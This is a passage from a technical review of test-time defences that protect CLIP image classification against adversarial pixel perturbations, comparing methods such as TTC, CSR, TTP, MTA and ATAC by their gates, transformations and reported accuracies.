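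The regularity also separates the two kinds of image only roughly. Xing and colleagues varied the threshold with two steps at 1/255:

| Threshold for $\tau$ | Robust accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.6 | 61.6 |
| 0.10 | 18.1 | 61.5 |
| 0.15 | 31.8 | 61.0 |
| 0.20 (default) | 39.2 | 59.8 |
| 0.30 | 43.9 | 54.2 |
| 0.40 | 44.5 | 47.8 |

With a good test, some threshold would give nearly the best figure in both columns. The default threshold lowers robust accuracy by five points to protect clean images, yet some of them are still counterattacked.

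The best threshold also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, whose tiny images are enlarged to fit CLIP's input, TTC's clean accuracy is exactly that of random noise alone, so the check apparently lets every clean image through. Raising the threshold to 0.4 lifts robust accuracy from 28.8% to 52.4%, so the default also lets many attacked images through. On ImageNet the same change adds only 2.5 points, so the default already catches most attacked images, but it also catches enough clean ones to lower clean accuracy by ten points.

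### Which way to move

The main objection to TTC is that moving away from a wrong embedding need not lead to the right one. In the earlier example, the attacked cat picture has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), which lies on the text embedding for "dog". Turning it 30 degrees towards "cat" gives (0.92, 0.39), which CLIP classifies correctly, but turning it 30 degrees the other way gives (0.12, 0.99), which CLIP still classifies as "dog". Both new embeddings are 0.52 from the starting point, so TTC's objective is the same for both. In 512 dimensions the embedding can move in many more directions, and TTC moves it in whichever one the encoder responds to most.

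*Diversifying Counterattacks* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same objective but searches more widely, because it argues that plain PGD settles too quickly on a narrow set of changes. At each step, its method, DOC, scales the gradient to length one, adds a small random vector at right angles to it, and averages the result with earlier steps (momentum). It then moves each pixel according to the sign of that average. The random vector works best at about a twentieth of the gradient's length. Because only the sign is used, the vector mainly affects pixels whose gradient is close to zero.

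With four steps on ViT-B/32, DOC reaches 31.0% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with the 21.2% that Jiang and colleagues measured for TTC. Nearly all of the gain comes from changing the search, so TTC was weak partly because of how it optimised its objective. DOC still uses no information about where the image should end up, and it needs a backward pass for every step.

CSR (contrastive spectral rectification) moves the image towards a target using a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail and keeps broad shapes and shading, much as blurring does. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* filtered 1,000 ImageNet images more and more strongly and compared the embedding of each filtered image with that of its unfiltered version. The similarity fell gradually for clean images and images with random noise, but sharply for attacked ones.

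Attacks seem to depend on fine detail because CLIP is most sensitive to it. An attack restricted to low frequencies needed a budget of 16/255 to do the damage that a high-frequency attack did with 2/255, and changes that large leave visible waves in the picture. Filtering out high frequencies therefore removes much of the attack, along with detail that CLIP needs for recognition.

CSR does not classify the filtered copy. It uses the copy's embedding $a$ as an anchor and changes the pixels of the received image so that the new embedding $z'$ moves towards $a$ and away from the received image's embedding $z$. It maximises the difference between two cosine similarities, which simplifies because all three embeddings have length one:

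$$z' \cdot a - z' \cdot z = z' \cdot (a - z)$$

The right-hand side is largest when $z'$ points along $a - z$, the direction from the received embedding to the filtered one. CSR thus uses the shift caused by filtering as an estimate of how to undo the attack, and gives higher scores for moving further in that direction, past the filtered copy. If the filtered cat picture has the embedding (0.96, 0.28), the embedding turned towards "cat" scores 0.13 and the one turned the other way scores −0.47. CSR therefore gives different scores to two moves that TTC scores equally.

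The optimisation takes three PGD steps of 2/255 within a budget of 4/255 and keeps the version with the highest score. At the start, $z'$ equals $z$, so their similarity is at its maximum and the repulsion has no gradient. The first step therefore follows the attraction alone.

The paper's ablation gives results for four groups of datasets. Weighting each group by its number of datasets gives these averages for ViT-B/16 at 1/255:

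| What CSR optimises | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Repulsion from the received embedding only | 35.5 |
| Attraction to the filtered copy only | 36.2 |
| Both, keeping the last step | 57.5 |
| Both, keeping the best step | 58.1 |

Attraction alone does little better than classifying the filtered copy directly, which scores 34.5% in the same test. This is expected, because the optimisation then only tries to reproduce that copy's embedding. Combining the two terms adds about 22 points, which supports the objection to TTC, since escaping helps much more when the defence is also given a direction.

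### How large is CSR's lead?

On ViT-B/16 at 1/255, CSR reaches 58.1%, compared with 51.2% for R-TPT and 24.5% for TTC over the same 16 datasets. Its clean accuracy is 62.9%, compared with 63.6% for undefended CLIP. On the larger ViT-L/14, CSR reaches 64.6% and R-TPT 60.4%.

On ViT-B/32, CSR's published lead is smaller. It averages 40.6%, against 37.6% for R-TPT and 30.9% for TTC, and both rival figures look low. R-TPT's average includes 29.4% on Caltech101, but in *TTP*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) measured 76.4% there with the same encoder and a stronger attack. Substituting their figure would raise R-TPT's average to about 40.4%, level with CSR. For TTC, Jiang and colleagues measured 40.1% on the same encoder, datasets and budget, close to the 39.2% that Xing and colleagues had published. CSR's advantage on this encoder may therefore be mostly in clean accuracy and speed.

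On four of the 16 datasets, CSR with ViT-B/16 classifies attacked images more accurately than clean ones, which affects what the robust figures mean. On Aircraft, undefended CLIP classifies 23.1% of the original images correctly, and CSR classifies 31.2% of the attacked versions correctly. So at least 8% of the images must be ones that CSR classifies correctly after the attack but CLIP misclassified before it.

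The effect is larger under stronger attacks. CSR's group results average 64.4% against 50-step PGD at 4/255, compared with 58.1% against the weaker attack. The 64.4% is also slightly higher than undefended CLIP's accuracy on clean images, which, taken literally, would mean that attacking an image and then running CSR improves classification.

The likely reason is that the attacker used the true label. PGD moves the embedding away from the text of the correct class, even if CLIP's answer was already wrong. A defence that reverses this movement and continues past the starting point therefore moves the embedding towards the correct class. The CSR paper offers a similar explanation, that attacked images contain information about the boundaries between classes. An ordinary photograph that CLIP misclassifies contains no such information.

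CSR scores lower against attacks that don't use the true label. On ImageNet at 4/255, it reaches 60.3% when PGD reduces the image's similarity to the correct text, 46.9% when PGD aims for a chosen wrong class, and 49.7% when PGD only pushes the embedding away from its original position. This drop of 11 to 13 points is what one would expect if the label had been helping CSR, though the attacks without the label may be harder to reverse for other reasons.

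TTC can show the same effect. In Jiang and colleagues' test at 1/255, its accuracy on PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images, is 65.1% under attack and 53.1% on clean images. Robust accuracy for defences of this kind therefore counts both images that the defence repaired and images that were easy to classify only because they had been attacked. Since nearly all published comparisons use attacks based on the true label, they may overstate how well such a defence would restore an image attacked in another way.

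### Gates: taking gradient steps only on suspicious images

Gradient steps on clean images waste time and can cause errors. To avoid this, a gate tests each image with one or two extra forward passes and runs the gradient steps only on images that fail.

TTC's check on $\tau$ is a gate of this kind, but a gate saves time only if the program skips the steps for images that pass. In the timing test in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, TTC took about as long on clean images as on attacked ones. CSR took about a sixth as long on clean images as on attacked ones.

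CSR's gate reuses the filtered copy to decide whether an image has been attacked. It computes the cosine similarity $z \cdot a$ between the embeddings of the received image and the filtered copy, and treats the image as attacked if the similarity is below 0.85. Otherwise the image goes to the classifier unchanged, whereas TTC adds noise even to images it considers clean.

TTP (test-time padding) adds a plain border 32 pixels wide to the image. It encodes the image with and without the border, and treats it as attacked if the cosine similarity between the two embeddings is 0.8 or less. Li and colleagues chose the border after comparing the encoder's attention maps. An attack draws attention away from the object and padding partly brings it back, so padding changes the embedding of an attacked image a lot and that of a clean image very little.

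TTC's gate flags images whose embeddings move too little under weak random noise, while the gates of CSR and TTP flag images whose embeddings move too much under filtering and padding, respectively. These tests are compatible because the changes affect the attacker's pattern differently. Weak noise leaves the pattern largely intact, so the embedding stays where the attack put it. Filtering removes much of the pattern and padding apparently disrupts it, so the attack no longer works as intended and the embedding shifts.

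*FPT-Noise* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses noise for both purposes. Its gate subtracts the drift under noise of 4/255 from the drift under noise of 32/255 and flags images for which the difference is large. The gate relies on the steep rise in drift that Xing and colleagues had seen in attacked images under strong noise. FPT-Noise also sets the noise strength for each image, then optimises the noise with TTC's objective, which requires backward passes through the encoder. It finishes by averaging over transformed copies, which is itself a defence, so its overall accuracy is weak evidence of how well the counterattack works alone.

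The CSR paper measures its gate by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen clean image looks more consistent than a randomly chosen attacked one. Against ten-step PGD at 1/255, the AUC is above 0.95 on all 15 datasets tested and mostly between 0.98 and 0.99. AUC covers all possible thresholds, so it does not give the share of attacks that CSR catches at its threshold of 0.85, or the share of clean images it wrongly flags.

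Li and colleagues report how accurately TTP distinguishes attacked images from clean ones at the threshold it actually uses, with ViT-B/32 and attacks at 4/255. Accuracy over eight datasets averages 98.7% with a white border, 98.5% with a black one and 95.8% with a border of random values. The lowest figure for a white border is 96.2%, on the texture dataset DTD. Both missed attacks and false alarms lower these figures. If the test used equal numbers of clean and attacked images, 98.7% accuracy means at most 2.6% of the clean ones were wrongly flagged as attacked.

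False alarms cost little accuracy in either defence:

| Defence | Encoder | Clean accuracy without defence (%) | Clean accuracy with defence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSR, 16 datasets | ViT-B/32 | 60.5 | 60.1 |
| CSR, 16 datasets | ViT-B/16 | 63.6 | 62.9 |
| CSR, 16 datasets | ViT-L/14 | 69.8 | 68.6 |
| TTP, 8 datasets | ViT-B/32 | 57.4 | 57.1 |
| TTP, 8 datasets | ViT-B/16 | 61.4 | 61.2 |
| TTP, 8 datasets | ViT-L/14 | 69.1 | 68.9 |

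Losses on some datasets are larger than the averages. With ViT-B/16, CSR loses 2.9 points on Food101 and 2.5 on StanfordCars, and with ViT-L/14 it loses 3.6 on Aircraft. Classes in these datasets often differ in small details, which a low-pass filter removes from clean images too. TTP's largest loss is 0.8 points, on Aircraft with ViT-L/14.

A gate can raise many false alarms with little loss of accuracy, because a clean image can go through the gradient steps and still receive the right label. False alarms also use computation. If one image in a thousand is attacked and the gate flags 2% of clean images, about 20 clean images go through the gradient steps for every attacked one, which is still far less work than processing all thousand.

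Missed attacks are more serious, because an image that passes the gate is left undefended. Li and colleagues give this as the main reason for TTC's poor results in their test, where 100-step PGD at 4/255 reduced its accuracy to 6.8% on ViT-B/32. In their plots, TTC's detection accuracy at the default threshold varies widely with the dataset and the encoder. An attacker who knows about a gate can also try to pass it.

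DOC replaces the yes-or-no decision with a continuous weight. It averages the cosine similarity between the image and several noisy copies, and uses the result to set the mix of counterattack and random noise. When Jiang and colleagues add DOC to TTC, clean accuracy rises from 55.7% to 58.2%. DOC saves no computation, because it still has to compute the full counterattack before mixing.

The DOC paper's description of this score contradicts its formula. According to the text, embeddings that stay steady under noise suggest a clean image, but the formula applies the strongest counterattack to those images, which is consistent with false stability. The experimental results match the formula, since raising the threshold strengthens the counterattacks and eventually lowers clean accuracy.

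### Tuning the border: TTP

After TTP flags an image, it makes 64 transformed views and keeps those with low-entropy predictions. It then puts the same adjustable border around each view it kept and takes one gradient step on the border's pixel values to lower the average entropy of the predictions. This is R-TPT's objective applied to pixels instead of words. Unlike TTC and CSR, TTP does not try to cancel the attack, since it leaves the picture inside the border unchanged.

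TTP's prediction is a weighted average over the views it has kept. The weights are a softmax over the scores $z_i \cdot z_{\text{pad}} - z_i \cdot z$, where $z_i$ is the embedding of view $i$, $z_{\text{pad}}$ is the embedding of the received image with the tuned border, and $z$ is its embedding without the border. The score has the same structure as CSR's objective, with the padded image replacing the filtered one, but TTP uses it to weight views rather than to change pixels.

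A flagged image takes much more compute in TTP than in CSR. TTP encodes all 64 views to find the low-entropy ones, then needs the equivalent of about three more forward passes for each view it keeps, two for the gradient step and one to encode the view with the new border. CSR needs about nine forward passes in total, six for its three gradient steps, two for the gate and one to classify the result. The gate therefore has a larger effect on average compute in TTP than in CSR.

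Against 100-step PGD at 4/255 on eight specialised datasets, TTP has a consistent lead over R-TPT:

| Encoder | R-TPT, robust (%) | TTP, robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 35.3 | 39.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 39.9 | 42.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | 49.6 | 51.6 |

R-TPT's 39.9% on ViT-B/16 equals its average after the Aircraft correction, so these results do not seem to contain that error. A-TPT scores higher than TTP on the same encoder, at 45.7%, but it backpropagates through the image encoder for every image.

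Li and colleagues also measured TTP without some of its parts:

| Parts used after detection | ViT-B/32, robust (%) | ViT-B/16, robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Border only | 37.5 | 38.0 |
| Border and weighted average | 38.3 | 39.5 |
| Border and gradient step | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| All three | 39.7 | 42.9 |

With the weighted average applied, TTP's gradient step adds 1.4 points on ViT-B/32 and 3.4 on ViT-B/16. Without the gradient step, TTP needs only forward passes and scores 38.3% on ViT-B/32, three points above R-TPT, but on ViT-B/16 it scores 0.4 points below R-TPT. Most of TTP's robustness, like R-TPT's, comes from transforming the image and combining the predictions. TTC and CSR depend much more on their gradients, because each classifies a single altered image and has no other views to combine.

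## Averaging predictions over transformed copies of the image

R-TPT and TTP get most of their robustness from combining predictions over several views, not from their gradient steps. A defender can therefore omit the gradient step and instead transform the image several times, run each copy through the image encoder and average the results.

### Why moving or blurring an image weakens an attack

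Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the loss rises by approximately

$$g \cdot \delta = \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

The attacker gives each $\delta_i$ the same sign as $g_i$, so every term is positive. Each term is tiny, but there is one for every pixel value, and together they change the loss a great deal.

If the defender shifts the image by a few pixels, each $\delta_i$ lands in a new position, where the gradient may have the opposite sign. If all the gradient entries were the same size and the signs still matched in 60% of positions, the other 40% of the terms would be negative, and the attack would keep a fifth of its effect ($0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$). Flips, crops and warps also misalign the perturbation with the gradient.

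Shifting the image disrupts the attack only because CLIP treats positions differently. Otherwise, the gradient would shift with the image and the attack would still work. CLIP's ViT encoders divide the image into a fixed grid of squares, 16 or 32 pixels wide in the ViT-B models, so a shift changes which pixels share a square. The object remains recognisable because its shape spans many pixels and CLIP's training photographs showed objects in many positions and sizes.

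Blurring, or low-pass filtering, replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbourhood. If the attacker changed four neighbouring pixels by +4, −4, +4 and −4 levels, their average change is zero, while a dark patch thirty pixels wide stays dark. Filtering does little against a smooth change, such as a shift in the colours of the whole picture.

Random noise does not move the perturbation or smooth it out, which may be why Xing and colleagues found that it barely helps.

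### Flips and crops: TTE

Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) introduced TTE for conventional image classifiers in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling*. TTE flips the image horizontally, pads it with a narrow border and cuts out crops of the original size, then averages the classifier's scores over the original and all the copies. They kept every transformation fixed and differentiable so that an attacker could take gradients through the average. Against such attacks, TTE raised the accuracy of adversarially trained models by only about two points.

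Xing and colleagues adapted TTE to CLIP with nine views: a flip, four crops and a flipped version of each crop. With ViT-B/32 and a perturbation budget of 1/255, TTE averages 33.3% robust accuracy over 16 datasets, about six points below TTC. Its clean accuracy is 61.8%, slightly above the 61.5% of undefended CLIP. At a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy falls to 7.8%.

TTE's results also vary a lot between runs. Over three runs at 1/255, its robust accuracy has a standard deviation of 4.0 points on average across datasets and 7.3 points on Pets, compared with an average of 0.02 for TTC. This is probably because TTE draws its crop positions at random once and reuses them for every image. If it drew new crops for each image, good and bad draws would largely cancel out over thousands of images.

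Pérez and colleagues tested all 81 possible crops with a four-pixel border on CIFAR-10, pairing each with the original image. Robust accuracy tended to rise as the crop moved further from the centre, except at the extreme corners. The type of transformation mattered more than the number of views. For one adversarially trained model, adding a single flip raised robust accuracy by 1.7 points, while adding four crops raised it by 0.2.

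### Stronger transformations: random views and perspective warps

A plain ensemble of random views draws new transformations for every image and gives each view equal weight. Sheng and colleagues tested one with the same 64 AugMix views that R-TPT uses. Li and colleagues tested another with 32 perspective warps, which move the four corners of the image by random amounts, as if someone had photographed it at an angle.

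The two tests appear to use the same attack, 100-step PGD at 4/255, since both papers list identical R-TPT results on seven datasets. The table gives averages over those seven for ViT-B/16 and leaves out Aircraft because of the error in Sheng and colleagues' figures.

| Defence | Views | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 1 | 66.7 | 0.0 |
| Plain average, AugMix | 64 | 63.4 | 35.2 |
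| R-TPT | 64 | 66.4 | 43.7 |
| Plain average, perspective warps | 32 | 64.4 | 47.0 |

Replacing AugMix with perspective warps adds about 12 points of robust accuracy with half as many views. In R-TPT, the reliability weights and the gradient step together add 8.5 points over plain averaging of predictions across AugMix views. On this evidence, choosing a better transformation improves robust accuracy more than tuning the prompt does, and it needs no backward pass.

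Over all eight datasets, the average over warps reaches 40.0% on ViT-B/32, compared with 35.3% for R-TPT. It also beats R-TPT by about three points on both ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. Li and colleagues claim that it beats earlier defences. This holds for R-TPT but not quite for TTP, which scores slightly higher on ViT-B/16 (43.0% against 42.7%).

TTE does much worse at this budget. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* reports that it averages 1.7% over Pets, Flowers102, Food101 and StanfordCars under 50-step PGD on ViT-B/16. Averaging over warps reaches 65.9% on Pets, 46.9% on Flowers102 and 41.8% on StanfordCars. A flip or a small crop moves the perturbation but can leave its pattern intact. A warp stretches different parts of the image by different amounts and interpolates between pixels, which also blurs fine detail. Li and colleagues instead attribute the advantage of warps to the direction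 in which they move the embedding.

Pérez and colleagues concluded that a transformation helps only if the model was trained with it. In their tests, crops reduced the robustness of a model trained without them. Blurring lowered another model's robust accuracy from 53.1% to between 45.7% and 50.2%, depending on the filter.

CLIP doesn't follow this rule. Radford and colleagues trained it with random crops as the only image transformation, yet perspective warps defend it better, and blurring helps too. One possible reason is that CLIP's training data was far more varied. Another is that the attackers in Pérez and colleagues' tests computed their perturbations through the blur, whereas the attackers in the CLIP tests did not expect it. Some of the benefit on CLIP may therefore depend on the attacker not knowing which transformation the defender uses.

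### Low-pass filtering alone

The version that needs the least compute filters the image once and classifies the result in a single forward pass, without averaging over views. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* includes this as a baseline. The table compares this baseline with TTE at 1/255. For ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, the averages weight each group of results by its number of datasets.

| Encoder | TTE, robust (%) | Low-pass filtering, robust (%) |
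|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 30.7 | 24.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 23.7 | 34.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | 37.4 | 48.4 |

One filtered copy scores about 11 points higher than TTE's average on two encoders, but 6 points lower on ViT-B/32. The 6-point gap is uncertain because TTE's results vary between runs, but the best transformation may well depend on the encoder. Against 50-step PGD at 4/255, accuracy with filtering on ViT-B/16 drops to about 22.5%.

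Filtering also removes detail that CLIP needs. With ViT-B/16, clean accuracy falls from 65.2% to 54.0% on StanfordCars and from 88.9% to 79.4% on Pets, where the classes differ in small features. On CIFAR-100 it rises from 59.6% to 63.4%, perhaps because those tiny images contain little real detail once enlarged. The paper gives the clean average over 16 datasets as 56.7%, but the individual results average 60.4%, about three points below the 63.6% for undefended CLIP.

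### How one bad view can tip the average

Plain averaging keeps the errors of every view. Suppose the attacked cat picture from the earlier example goes into an average with four cropped copies. CLIP gives "cat" a probability of 60% on each crop and 2% on the attacked original. Four of the five views favour "cat", but the average probability is

$$\frac{4 \times 0.60 + 0.02}{5} = 0.484$$

and the defence answers "dog". A majority vote would have answered "cat".

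Averaging the scores before the softmax, as TTE does, makes the problem worse. The log ratio of the "cat" probability to the "dog" probability is 0.41 for each crop and −3.89 for the original. The mean is −0.45, which corresponds to a "cat" probability of 39%. When the defender averages probabilities, a single view can change the result by at most 20 percentage points here. Scores have no such limit, so one sufficiently confident prediction can outweigh any number of uncertain ones.

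More views reduce the influence of any single one. If one of 64 views gives "cat" a probability of 2%, the other 63 need to average only 50.8% for the overall average to reach 50%. An attack that survives many of the transformations is harder to average out. If 20 of the 64 views still give "cat" 2%, the remaining 44 need to average 72%. Bad views also occur without an attack, for example when a crop contains only background.

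### Searching for the densest group of views: MTA

R-TPT handles bad views by giving less weight to embeddings that lie far from their neighbours. MTA also weights the views, but it estimates the weights and a central embedding together. Zanella and Ben Ayed (2024) designed MTA to improve accuracy on clean images. In *On the test-time zero-shot generalization of vision-language models*, they argue that useful views should lie close together, while degenerate ones lie apart and pull a plain mean towards them.

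MTA builds on mean shift, a standard method for finding the point where data are densest. Let $z_i$ be the embedding of view $i$, $u_i$ its weight and $m$ the central embedding that MTA is looking for. The closeness of a view to $m$ is

$$G_i(m) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|z_i - m\|^2}{h_i^2}\right)$$

It is 1 when the view lies at $m$ and falls towards zero with distance. The bandwidth $h_i$ sets how fast it falls. MTA computes $h_i^2$ as the mean squared distance from view $i$ to the nearest 30% of the other views.

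A second quantity measures how far CLIP's predictions for two views agree:

$$w_{ij} = \sum_k p^i_k\, p^j_k$$

Here $p^i_k$ is the probability of class $k$ for view $i$. The agreement is 1 if both predictions are certain of the same class and 0 if they are certain of different ones. MTA sets $w_{ii}$ to zero so that a view cannot support itself. It then looks for the $m$ and the weights that maximise

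$$\sum_i u_i\, G_i(m) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,u_i u_j + \lambda_u H(u)$$

subject to the weights being non-negative and adding up to one. The first term places $m$ in a dense region, and the second favours groups of views with similar predictions. The entropy $H(u)$ spreads the weights out, since otherwise a few views could take nearly all of the weight. Zanella and Ben Ayed use $\lambda = 4$ and $\lambda_u = 0.2$ for every dataset and encoder.

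MTA encodes 64 views, the received image and 63 random crops. It starts with $m$ at the embedding of the received image and all weights equal, then alternates between two updates. With $m$ fixed, it repeats the following until the weights settle:

$$u_i \leftarrow \frac{\exp\left(\left[G_i(m) + \lambda\sum_j w_{ij}u_j\right]/\lambda_u\right)}{\sum_l \exp\left(\left[G_l(m) + \lambda\sum_j w_{lj}u_j\right]/\lambda_u\right)}$$

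With the weights fixed, it repeatedly moves $m$ to a weighted average of the views:

$$m \leftarrow \frac{\sum_i u_i\, G_i(m)\, z_i}{\sum_i u_i\, G_i(m)}$$

Once the weights and $m$ stop changing, MTA picks the class whose text embedding has the largest dot product with $m$. All of these steps use stored embeddings and predictions, so MTA needs no backward pass.

The weights improve accuracy on clean images. Across 15 datasets with ViT-B/16, Zanella and Ben Ayed report 62.1% accuracy for plain CLIP, 59.9% for mean shift with equal weights and 64.1% for MTA.

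MTA does worse than a plain average on attacked images. Sheng and colleagues ran both on the same AugMix views. Over the seven datasets in the earlier table, MTA reaches 30.7% robust accuracy with ViT-B/16, compared with 35.2% for the plain average. The gap is larger with ResNet-50 at 1/255, where MTA reaches 32.4% and the plain average reaches 44.8%.

MTA's starting point may explain this. At first, $m$ is the embedding of the attacked image, so that image has a closeness of 1. If the crops are far enough away that their closeness is near zero, the difference in closeness alone gives the attacked image $e^{1/0.2} \approx 148$ times the weight of each crop. Agreement among the crops can overcome that advantage, but only if CLIP is confident about them.

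Suppose an attacked original has a "cat" probability of 2% and MTA combines it with 63 crops. If CLIP gives "cat" a probability of 60% on every crop, the original still gets about 16 times the weight of each crop in MTA's first update. If the probability is 90%, each crop gets more than 5,000 times the weight of the original. Later updates change these numbers, but the results with ViT-B/16 are consistent with this pattern. MTA stays within three points of the plain average on Caltech101 and Pets, where CLIP is usually right, but falls about eight points behind on StanfordCars and nine on DTD.

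### The loss on clean images

Strong transformations can make a clean image harder to classify, and plain averaging applies them to every image, with no check to exempt clean ones. In Li and colleagues' tests on ViT-B/32, averaging over warps lowers clean accuracy on EuroSAT from 35.8% to 26.3%. The average drop across the other seven datasets is only 1.3 points.

Other strong transformations also lower clean accuracy on EuroSAT. AugMix views lower it from 42.2% to 28.2% with ViT-B/16, and mean shift over random crops with equal weights lowers it from 42.0% to 24.7%. MTA limits the loss to about three points. TTE uses milder crops and flips and reaches 44.4% on ViT-B/32, compared with 42.6% for undefended CLIP. A satellite image of a river or a motorway may depend on one narrow feature, which a strong crop can remove.

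Li and colleagues varied the strength of the warps on Caltech101, using AGC rather than a plain average. As the warps became stronger, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose until the distortion damaged the picture too much, and then fell. They chose a medium strength, where robust accuracy was highest.

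## Moving the embedding with the help of transformed copies: ATAC and AGC

If CLIP still places most transformed copies of an attacked cat picture closer to "dog" than to "cat", the average of their embeddings will be closer to "dog" too. But the copies usually lie nearer to the right answer than the attacked picture does, so the defender can use them to choose a direction in which to move the picture's embedding. ATAC and AGC measure the shift from the received image's embedding to those of its copies, then move the embedding in the same direction, often well past the copies. CSR does something similar, but it changes the pixels with gradient steps instead of changing the embedding directly.

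### Why going past the views helps

Write the attacked embedding as $z = c + d$, where $c$ is the embedding of the clean picture and $d$ is the displacement that the attack added. Suppose a transformation leaves a fraction $\rho$ of that displacement in place. Each view also moves for reasons unrelated to the attack, but much of this cancels in the average, which is then $\bar z \approx c + \rho d$. Moving $\alpha$ times the distance from $z$ to $\bar z$ gives

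$$z + \alpha(\bar z - z) \approx c + \left[1 - \alpha(1-\rho)\right] d$$

If $\rho$ is 0.6, stopping at the average ($\alpha = 1$) leaves 60% of the attack's displacement. Going 2.5 times as far removes all of it, and going 7 times as far overshoots the clean embedding by 1.8 times the original displacement.

This model treats the sphere as flat and assumes that the attack displaces every view in the same direction. Jang and colleagues' measurements suggest that the second assumption is only partly true for single views, but it seems to hold much better for averages. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the average shift of an attacked picture's views with the direction from the attacked embedding to the clean one. On five datasets with ViT-B/16, the two directions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.96.

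The DBD defence is closely related to ATAC, and it was much more robust when it moved the embedding further. Across 15 datasets and three attack settings, using the average of the views as the new embedding gave 34.8% robust accuracy, while moving 2.5 times as far in the same direction gave 92.1%.

Exactly restoring the clean embeddings would only give undefended CLIP's clean accuracy, 60.6% in these tests, so the 2.5-fold step must do more than undo the attack. As with CSR, this is probably because the attacker used the true label.

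A clean image has no attack displacement, so its average shift comes only from the transformations. A long step then exaggerates the effect of a rotation, for example, and can easily change the prediction. ATAC and AGC limit the correction on clean images in different ways.

### ATAC: five views and a long step

ATAC, which dates from November 2025, makes five copies of the received image: a horizontal flip and rotations of 15 and 30 degrees in each direction. It encodes them along with the original, which takes six forward passes. If the image looks attacked, ATAC replaces its embedding with

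$$z' = z + 7(\bar z - z)$$

and rescales the result to length one.

The formula printed in *ATAC* has the opposite sign. It defines each drift vector as the original embedding minus the view's embedding, then adds seven times the average drift to the original, which moves the embedding away from the views. The pseudocode in the appendix repeats the error. In the model above, with $\rho = 0.6$, the printed rule would multiply the attack's displacement by 3.8. The experiments almost certainly used the rule given here, because the printed one would be very unlikely to produce the published robustness. Measurements by Liu and colleagues also show that the clean embedding lies on the same side of the original as the views.

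Taking dot products with the text embeddings shows what such a long step does. Before rescaling, which does not affect the ranking, the new score for class $k$ is

$$z' \cdot t_k = z \cdot t_k + 7\left(\bar z \cdot t_k - z \cdot t_k\right)$$

ATAC therefore gives a lot of weight to how much each class's similarity changes when CLIP embeds the transformed copies. In the running example, the attacked cat picture has the embedding (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the embeddings of its five views average (0.67, 0.74).

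| | "cat" | "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the attacked image | 0.960 | 1.000 |
| Similarity of the average view | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| Change | +0.020 | −0.006 |
| Score after ATAC's step | 1.100 | 0.958 |

The average view still favours "dog", so plain averaging would fail. ATAC answers "cat" because "cat" gained similarity while "dog" lost some.

ATAC was not the first defence to correct the image embedding directly, although its paper presents it as the first. According to Malik and colleagues, AOM, published earlier in 2025, uses the same kind of step, computed from noisy copies.

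### How ATAC decides whether to act

ATAC's gate measures whether the views all shift in the same direction. It averages the cosine similarity between each view's shift and the mean shift:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\left(z_i - z,\; \bar z - z\right)$$

ATAC applies the correction only if $C$ is above 0.85. Reversing the sign of every drift does not change $C$, so this check works as printed.

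The threshold is less strict than it looks, because each shift is part of the mean it is compared with. If all the shifts have the same length and any two of them have a cosine similarity of $\kappa$, then

$$C = \sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\kappa}{n}}$$

With five views, completely unrelated shifts ($\kappa = 0$) already score 0.45, and a score of 0.85 requires a $\kappa$ of about 0.65.

Clean images probably score well above 0.45. Suppose a clean original is one more point in the same cloud as its views. Every shift then starts from that point, so all the shifts share its offset from the centre of the cloud. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, this alone makes $\kappa$ about 0.5 and $C$ 0.77. That is below the threshold by a fairly narrow margin, which fits what happened when *ATAC* varied the threshold on six datasets. At 0.7 or below, the gate no longer protected clean images and clean accuracy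 became extremely low. Higher thresholds protected more clean images but left more attacked ones uncorrected.

The length of the step matters much less. Accuracy barely changed once the multiplier was 3 or more, because rescaling the embedding to length one removes most of the difference. If the average view has length one and lies 56 degrees from the received embedding, a multiplier of 3 turns the embedding by 97 degrees and a multiplier of 7 turns it by 110 degrees. No multiplier can turn it by more than 118 degrees.

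### ATAC's results

*ATAC* tests the defence on 13 datasets with ViT-B/32, against ten-step PGD at 4/255.

| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 62.6 | 0.1 |
| TTE | 63.0 | 8.6 |
| TTC | 58.7 | 19.7 |
| R-TPT | 60.4 | 33.1 |
| ATAC | 60.2 | 80.9 |

R-TPT's figure looks somewhat low. On the seven datasets shared by the two papers, it averages 29.4% here and 34.5% in the tests by Li and colleagues, who used the same encoder and budget but ten times as many attack steps. Correcting for this gap of about 5 points would make little difference to the 48-point lead.

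ATAC classifies attacked images more accurately than clean ones on all 13 datasets. The most extreme case is Country211, where the task is to name the country where a photograph was taken. Undefended CLIP classifies 15.3% of the clean photographs correctly, and ATAC classifies 65.6% of the attacked ones correctly. At least half of the photographs are therefore ones that CLIP misclassifies before the attack and ATAC classifies correctly after it, presumably with help from the true label.

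Clean accuracy falls by 2.4 points on average, with the largest losses on CIFAR-10 (5.7 points) and EuroSAT (5.3). The gate leaves unflagged images unchanged, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 7% of the clean CIFAR-10 images that CLIP had classified correctly.

ATAC does worse against a weaker attack. At 1/255, its robust accuracy averages 60.0%, above R-TPT's 50.7%, but R-TPT is ahead on StanfordCars (43.8% against 27.1%) and Caltech101 (79.3% against 72.4%). A weaker attack displaces the embedding less, so the views' shifts are probably less consistent and the gate misses more images.

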